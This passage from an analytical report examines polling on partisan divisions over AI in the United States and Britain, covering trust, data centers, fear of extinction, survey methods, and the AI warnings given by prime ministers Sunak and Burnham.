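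| The same | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 | Pew Research Center |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | February to March 2026, 1,330 adults | 77% | 53% | +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The same | June to July 2026, 1,320 adults | 80% | 58% | +22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centers "in your area" | February to March 2026 | 57% | 39% | +18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
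| The same | June to July 2026 | 69% | 54% | +15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Nationally, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in AI companies in both years, because a 6-point rise among Democrats offset a 7-point fall among Republicans. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI, almost the same share as in 2023. That stable figure could also hide opposite changes in the two parties.

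Views on regulation changed less. Majorities of both parties told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the Republican majority grew slightly. The gap between the parties fell from 24 points to 22, but a gap of that size in a survey this large has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop is not evidence that the parties are converging.

Some companies' reputations have quickly become partisan. In an annual survey by Axios and the pollster Harris that scores the best-known companies in the United States, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. These are points on a reputation score, so they cannot be compared directly with the percentages in the tables. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was only 1 point in 2026. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and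 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

Views of AI's economic effects already differ by party. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They asked how AI would affect things such as prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would replace or help workers.

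The researchers sorted the answers with latent class analysis, a method that assumes each person belongs to one of a few hidden types, and that a person's type determines how likely they are to give each answer. The computer searches for the set of types that best fits the answers. For example, if people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect it to harm consumers, the method will put many of them in the same type.

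Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein and colleagues found four types of belief about AI. A significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat to both consumers and workers. These people preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on businesses, to policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. The four types also matched people's existing political preferences, so Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily use the divisions over AI for partisan purposes.

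Dolan suggests that voters adopt the views of their chosen leaders. A single survey cannot show this, because people who already distrust big business may both vote for a party that wants to restrain it and expect AI companies to treat workers badly, even if no politician has mentioned AI.

The study also doesn't cover catastrophic risk. Someone who expects AI to take millions of jobs may still think extinction is science fiction. But politicians often discuss the two together, as Blumenthal did in the Senate's first hearing. When a warning of extinction comes with a plan to protect jobs, voters may split over it according to the economic beliefs they already hold.

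### Many voters credit neither party

In the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, far more than trusted either one. When pollsters press people to choose, the parties get almost equal support. In April 2026, Fox News found that voters preferred Democrats by 51% to 46%, and that 13% of Republicans preferred Democrats. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Both leads were within the margin of error.

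The overall result was even, but it differed by age and sex. Rothschild reports that Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, and Democrats led by 7 points on both the economy and immigration. Rothschild's explanation is that neither party has kept to a clear position. Trump wants to build quickly while other Republicans are more cautious, and Democrats call the issue urgent without agreeing on a plan.

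Partisans still take sides when a question names politicians. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump. 73% of Democrats said better, and 68% of Republicans said worse. In each party 22% expected no difference, compared with 10% when the question was about the economy. Party loyalty seems to shape views of who should handle AI only somewhat less than it does on older issues.

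### Testing the explanations

Any explanation has to account for a large reversal in trust and a smaller, uneven change in beliefs about danger.

The change of president explains the reversal in trust well. People tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it, and Trump replaced Joe Biden between Pew's two surveys. Democrats and Republicans similarly swapped views on the budget deficit between the Bush and Obama presidencies. If this is the main cause, the gap should reverse again when a Democrat next becomes president. CBS News also found that most Democrats doubted government policy would ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

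The parties also traded places in their views of AI companies. A new president does not explain this, since the companies did not change hands, but their leaders' ties to the administration might. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic offers some support for this explanation. Anthropic angered the administration in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Republicans and Democrats rate it almost the same. But if voters simply followed the White House, Republicans should rate Anthropic clearly lower than Democrats do. Perhaps few people had heard of the dispute, or perhaps Republicans' warmer feelings about AI companies in general offset its effect.

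Trump's own statements about AI reached Republicans only in part. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, took place on 15 and 16 September 2026, just after he dismissed the calls for a slowdown. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives these figures for Republicans:

| Question | Answer | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's handling of his job as president | Approve | 77% |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | Approve | 40% |
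| | Not sure | 42% |
| What Trump prioritizes most in AI | Innovation | 42% |
| | Safety | 28% |
| | Not sure | 30% |
| What they prioritize themselves | Safety | 73% |

Fewer than half of Republicans knew that Trump favored innovation, and more than a quarter thought he held the opposite view, perhaps because some assumed that a president they like agrees with them about safety. Since most Republicans had not received his cue, it could have a much larger effect once more of his supporters learn his position.

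Independents might serve as a rough comparison group, since they have no party to follow. If Republican cues had moved Republicans, independents should look more like Democrats, but the poll results are mixed. In the April Fox News poll, 64% of independents had an unfavorable opinion of AI, close to the Democrats' 61%. In Annenberg's summer survey, however, 61% of independents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, close to the Republicans' 58%.

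Alarming incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, should worry voters of both parties. They may have helped to raise concern about extinction among liberals, but they cannot by themselves explain why conservatives' concern did not rise. They also seem to have had little effect on how people expect AI to affect their daily lives. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. A worse incident might have more effect. In a discussion published by the magazine The Argument, one participant feared that it would take a crisis to make AI a pressing issue for the public.

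In about four months, opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, even though Trump wants to expand AI as fast as possible. Voters apparently don't need cues from politicians to form opinions about data centers that might be built near their homes. But people did not become more pessimistic about AI itself over the same period. Anger about data centers therefore doesn't explain the partisan gaps well, and it may not turn into fear of catastrophe.

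Education and occupation explain why Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analyzed surveys of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was not statistically significant among people with the same level of education. Among people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were more likely to use it frequently.

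Differences in education alone could make Democratic workers more likely than Republican workers to use AI frequently. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 50% of graduates and 15% of other workers use AI frequently, whatever their party. If 43% of Democratic workers and 29% of Republican workers are graduates, then about 30% of Democratic workers and 25% of Republican workers will be frequent users.

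Beliefs about losing jobs to AI followed a different pattern. Bloom and Makridis found no clear partisan difference through 2025, then a gap of 4.2 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. Workers' education and occupations change slowly, so they can hardly explain a gap that appeared within a few months, unless AI had suddenly begun to threaten the jobs Democrats tend to hold. The same applies to age. Axios points out that young people lean towards the Democrats and fear for entry-level jobs, which helps explain why a gap exists but not why OpenAI's gap grew so fast.

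The change of president is the best-supported of these explanations, but mainly for trust. For fear of catastrophe, no explanation has comparable support.

### What repeated polls cannot show

Most of these trends come from repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same question to new people each time, which cannot separate cues from other news. Conservatives' concern about extinction fell by 1 point between 2023 and 2026, so if only information and cues mattered,

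−1 = information effect + cue effect.

The polls are equally consistent with two explanations. News about AI and cues from Republican politicians may each have had little or no effect on conservatives' concern. Or the news may have raised conservatives' concern by 19 points, as much as liberals' concern rose, while the cues lowered it by 20.

Parties also gain and lose supporters. Suppose a tenth of the Republicans in Pew's 2025 survey were newcomers to the party, and only a fifth of those newcomers were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if nobody had changed their mind since 2023, the Republican figure would have fallen from 59% to 55%, almost half of the drop Pew found.

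Panel surveys, which interview the same people again, would remove this problem. Annenberg's is one: 1,241 people took part in both of its 2026 surveys. Their answers confirm that individuals really turned against data centers, with opposition rising by 12.5 points among them. They also make the estimate more precise. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then

margin of error with a panel ≈ margin of error with new people × √(1 − r).

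For data centers, r was 0.55, so the margin should shrink by about a third. It actually shrank by about a quarter, from 4.9 points to 3.6, the same improvement as nearly doubling the sample. For AI's expected impact on the country, r was 0.64. Many people therefore changed their answer within four months, as would happen if answers depended on whatever came to mind that day.

To measure Trump's influence, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after he said something new, and ask each time what they thought his position was. They could then see whether Republicans who had learned his position became less worried than those who had not, and whether the worry came first. Lenz studied earlier campaigns this way. This method would be weaker than an experiment, because people who learn a president's position follow the news more closely and may have heard other things.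 Researchers could solve that by choosing some of the people at random and telling them what Trump had said.

Long-running data on attitudes to AI are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources, one on whether workers fear automation and the other on whether people think robots will surpass human intelligence. Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers behind the *Public Opinion Quarterly* study, plans to ask 2,000 people in each of four surveys over 18 months how they expect AI to affect work, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. The planned surveys do not cover extinction, but one added question would let researchers track fear of catastrophe alongside economic beliefs.

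## British prime ministers' warnings and British opinion

British prime ministers from both main parties have warned that people could lose control of AI. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, did so in October 2023, and Andy Burnham, of Labour, did so in November 2026. Donald Trump, by contrast, has called warnings about AI exaggerated. Britain therefore comes closer than the United States to having national leaders from both main parties endorse such warnings, although the two British warnings came three years apart and under different governments.

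### What Sunak said

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said he had to be honest about AI's dangers, even though a speech about its opportunities would have been easier. He warned that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He then quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed that May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

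Immediately after the quotation, he reassured people that they did not need to lose sleep over this risk "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead, the government would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test new models and propose an international panel of experts modeled on the one that assesses climate science.

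Voters could take very different messages from Sunak's speech, depending on how much of it reached them. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) gave only the alarming part. Readers learned only well into the article that Sunak did not want to be alarmist. It also quoted a government paper, published alongside the speech, which said there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems.

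At Bletchley Park, Sunak repeated that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics or nuclear war, and that experts disagreed. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". British voters had now heard about AI catastrophe from their own prime minister and from very different kinds of government.

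### Sunak's critics

Labour's shadow science secretary, Peter Kyle, told Sunak to "back up his words" and complained that the government had still made no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. A Labour voter who heard this would have learned that Labour wanted stricter rules than the Conservatives, and would have had no partisan reason to doubt the danger.

The sharpest attack came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, said she was "deeply disturbed" that he had invited China to the AI summit and asked him to withdraw the invitation. Trade unions warned him not to forget the threat AI already posed to jobs. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023) mentions complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. The complaint about hypothetical risks comes closest to dismissing catastrophe, but it was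 not a party's position.

Gill, who works at the Institute for Government, a think tank, also suggested that Sunak may have taken up the subject to leave a legacy or to distract from problems at home, but thought the summit "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". If Gill was right about the votes, Sunak was not simply following public opinion.

### Opinion around the summit

The speech and the summit had no visible effect on British opinion. In the week of the summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that when AI came up, 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival and half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures were essentially the same as in May, as were the answers to every other question in the survey.

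Only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters told YouGov they were confident that current and future British governments could regulate AI effectively. If about 500 supporters of each party answered, the margin of error on that 4-point gap would also be about 4 points, so the parties may not have differed. In the US, the partisan gap in trust in the government to regulate AI reversed when the presidency changed hands. But YouGov asked about future governments as well as the current one, so a Labour voter who distrusted Sunak could have been thinking of a future Labour government.

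YouGov's survey cannot rule out a small effect. If each round had 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on a change from 18% would be about 2.4 points. A 10-point rise among a fifth of voters would add only 2 points to the national figure, so YouGov would probably have missed it.

May was also a poor starting point. That month, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began speaking publicly about AI's dangers, and the experts published the statement that Sunak later quoted. People surveyed then may already have heard much of what Sunak would say in October. YouGov's article does not give its interview dates, so some people may have answered the second survey before the summit began, or even before the speech.

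### Separating a speech from the week's news

Sunak was not the only leader talking about AI that week. Joe Biden issued his order on safety tests four days after the speech. Comparing supporters of the two parties can partly separate the effects of the speech from those of other news:

Conservative change = information effect + in-party cue effect + other news

Labour change = information effect + out-party cue effect + other news

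If other news affects both groups equally, subtracting the second line from the first removes that effect and leaves the difference between the two cue effects. Researchers could then see whether Sunak's party label had opened a partisan gap. But the subtraction also removes the information effect, so it cannot show whether his warning raised concern across the country.

It also needs large samples. With 500 supporters of each party in each survey, the margin of error on the difference between the two parties' changes would be nearly 7 points. Few speeches are likely to have an effect that large.

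### What people name without a prompt

Most surveys prompt people to think about AI catastrophe by asking about it. The research organization Rethink Priorities avoided this in the summer of 2024 by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. More people named asteroids and other cosmic events than AI.

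In 2023, YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three. About 17% chose AI or robots, a higher share than in the 2024 survey, even though people made fewer choices in 2023, about two each on average. Many people may find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down. Sunak had mentioned it prominently nine months before the 2024 survey, but fewer than one in ten people named it.

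Supporters of Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. They did not get the idea from the party's 2024 manifesto, which did not raise concerns about AI. Rethink Priorities urges caution about this result because it may come from the limit of three answers. Someone who thinks of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics before AI has no room left to name AI, but would have room if they did not believe climate change was dangerous. The researchers recommend asking supporters of each party to rate the risk from AI directly, which would remove this problem.

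### Concern rose while ministers promoted AI

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In office, it put more effort into spreading AI use. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed to improve public services and productivity, and ministers called AI "a golden opportunity". The next month, the government renamed Sunak's institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security.

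The public became warier in the same period. ONS (2026), the national statistics office, asked adults in Great Britain whether AI brings more benefits or more risks:

| Answer | November 2023 | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More risks than benefits | 26% | 25% | 38% |
| Don't know | 12% | 10% | 5% |

Some of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion. But between the first and last surveys, the "more risks" group grew by 12 points and the "don't know" group shrank by only 7, so at least 5 points must have come from other groups. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally also rose, from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026.

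Prime ministers' warnings don't explain this well. The figure barely moved in the nine months after Sunak's summit, then rose by 13 points while the government was mostly promoting AI. Experience of AI, news coverage and worry about work are more likely causes. The share of adults who called employment an important national issue rose from 31% to 54% between June 2024 and June 2026, and nearly half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk.

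The ONS survey measures unease about AI rather than fear of catastrophe. It introduced AI with examples such as Alexa, product recommendations and medical diagnosis before asking its questions. The harms people chose most often were fake information, misuse of personal data and cybercrime. The first survey took place in the month of the summit, so it does not measure opinion before Sunak's speech. The published results do not separate respondents by party.

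### An appeal from backbenchers of several parties

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, both signed. Fifteen of the signatories had been government ministers.

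The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The dispute over superintelligence set a Labour government against a group that included some of its own members, so voters could not have told from it which party was worried about AI. But the signatories were only about one in twenty members of the two houses, and many sat in the unelected House of Lords. The campaign group ControlAI published their letter, and many people probably never heard of it.

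Ministers also sent mixed messages. On 1 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). A week later, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government that wanted to lead the world on AI rules but was struggling to agree how far they should go and which risks to address.

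### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham took a much clearer position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. His central demand was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He feared that AI would soon build its own successors with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

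| | Sunak, October 2023 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest danger he named | Human extinction | Loss of human control |
| How near or likely | Uncertain and unlikely | "A dangerous tipping point" |
| Main proposals | A testing institute and an international panel of experts | An international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety |

Burnham's announcement was in one sense milder than Sunak's speech, because it did not mention extinction. But Burnham described a risk that was close, while Sunak had described a remote one that people did not need to worry about yet. Burnham wanted other countries to accept four principles: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He also created a cabinet committee on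 AI, which he will chair.

The Labour prime minister's warning drew on work by the institute that Sunak, a Conservative, had founded and a Labour government had kept. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a letter to the prime minister in which the institute's leaders said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Both parties' support for the institute may be a more durable form of agreement than two similar speeches. The experiment by Flores and colleagues on COVID-19 policies suggests that voters who distrust Labour may still listen to the institute's experts.

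Any rise in concern after 30 November will be very hard to attribute to Burnham's warning, because people waiting for benefit payments had a separate reason to fear AI. On the same day, Burnham said that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had been "enabled using AI tools". The department had taken some services offline the week before, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks.

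Comparing parties works for Sunak's speech but would not solve the problem here. The attack might alarm everyone, but Conservative and Reform voters might also blame Labour for failing to protect its own computers. The attack would then affect the parties' voters differently, and comparing them would count anger over the attack as a response to Burnham's party label.

Burnham's appeal was also closer to existing opinion than Sunak's. By the summer, 38% of adults already thought AI brought more risks than benefits, and members of several parties had asked him to act, so he may have been following voters as much as leading them.

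By early December the other parties had had less than a week to respond, but journalists were already looking for a partisan split. On 4 December PoliticsHome published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). So far there are only hints of where the parties will divide. Individual Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had signed the September letter, which asked for more than Burnham offered. A party that wanted to oppose him could use Trump's argument that the country needs to win the AI race rather than accept international guardrails.

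### Party or underlying values

British voters can disagree about AI without cues from party leaders. For the British Social Attitudes series (*BSA 42*), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people about eight uses of AI. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. They grouped people by their answers to standard questions about values, not by the party they supported.

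Each use's score, from −3 to +3, is the benefit a person saw in it minus their level of concern. Right-wing respondents were more positive than left-wing respondents about every use except driverless cars, which both groups rated equally. The widest left-right gap was over software that decides who is eligible for welfare, which scored −0.6 on the left and +0.2 on the right. Police use of facial recognition scored 0.7 among libertarians and 1.6 among authoritarians. People seem to have applied their existing views on welfare and policing to the new technology.

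Left-wing respondents also worried more about jobs. For example, 62% of them thought robotic care assistants would lead to job losses, compared with 44% of right-wing respondents. A politician who ties a warning of catastrophe to unemployment would therefore start with a more receptive audience on the left. The study of economic beliefs by Borwein and colleagues suggests the same for North America.

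Political values made much less difference to views on regulation. Laws that prohibit some uses of AI and guide the rest would make 76% of the left and 70% of the right more comfortable with the technology. The gap was a little wider between libertarians (77%) and authoritarians (67%). Income and digital skills predicted the answers better than political values did. But respondents were asked what would make them comfortable, not whether they supported a law, and someone could find a rule reassuring and still think it would cost too much.

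NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the study, said that political values "strongly influenced" attitudes to AI, but the report itself describes the links between left-right values and people's views of AI's uses as relatively weak. The report also cannot show whether values matter more than party, because it does not compare the two. Researchers would need to test whether Labour and Conservative voters with the same values still give different answers. None of the eight uses in the study involves catastrophe, and a person's view of facial recognition is weak evidence of whether they expect AI to escape human control.

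### Britain and the United States compared

Partisan sorting over AI catastrophe should be slower in Britain than in the United States for three reasons. First, British voters have more parties to choose from, so when Labour gives a warning, everyone else does not automatically know which side to take. A Liberal Democrat may see Labour as a rival on some issues and an ally on others. Second, the main parties have been less hostile to each other on this subject, since Labour criticized Sunak for doing too little, not for inventing a danger. Third, supporters of both main parties have seen a prime minister from their own party give a serious warning.

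Having more parties also limits how much any one of them can reduce public concern. Suppose a party mocks the danger and concern falls by 12 points among its own supporters. National concern falls by 6 points in a country with two equal parties, and by 3 if the party has only a quarter of voters. But competition between parties can also end an agreement, as when Reform UK's opposition to net zero helped break up Britain's climate consensus.

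The British record is consistent with the claim that cross-party endorsement delays sorting, but it doesn't support the claim more strongly than that, partly because it is unclear how far British voters have sorted. YouGov's comparison of Conservative and Labour voters is three years old and was about trust in governments. The later ONS and British Social Attitudes figures do not divide people by party. Reform voters' answers in 2024 suggest a difference, but in the opposite direction from what party cues would predict.

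Small partisan gaps in Britain in 2023 would also not need a specifically British explanation. American liberals and conservatives were then about equally worried that AI would end the human race, although they had no equivalent of Sunak's summit. They moved apart later, while a president from one side was dismissing the danger. Britain may have avoided the same split because its leaders endorsed the warning, or because nobody prominent opposed it. These explanations are hard to separate because a party that endorses a warning also doesn't attack it.

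Agreement was also easy because Sunak asked voters and companies to give up almost nothing, and Labour's promised binding rules were not yet law when Burnham spoke. Politicians in Britain and the United States have therefore argued over different questions. American parties have argued over whether to override state laws and block dangerous models, while British leaders have mostly argued over how seriously to take a problem that few voters think of unprompted.

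Burnham's warning could provide better evidence if a pollster asks supporters of every party the same question about AI catastrophe now and again after the other leaders have taken positions. If Kemi Badenoch or Reform's Nigel Farage dismissed the danger and their voters stayed as worried as Labour's, the years of agreement between the parties would seem to have protected against a partisan split in public opinion. If those voters quickly followed their leaders, as Danish voters did when their party reversed its welfare policies, the agreement would have prevented a split only while it lasted.
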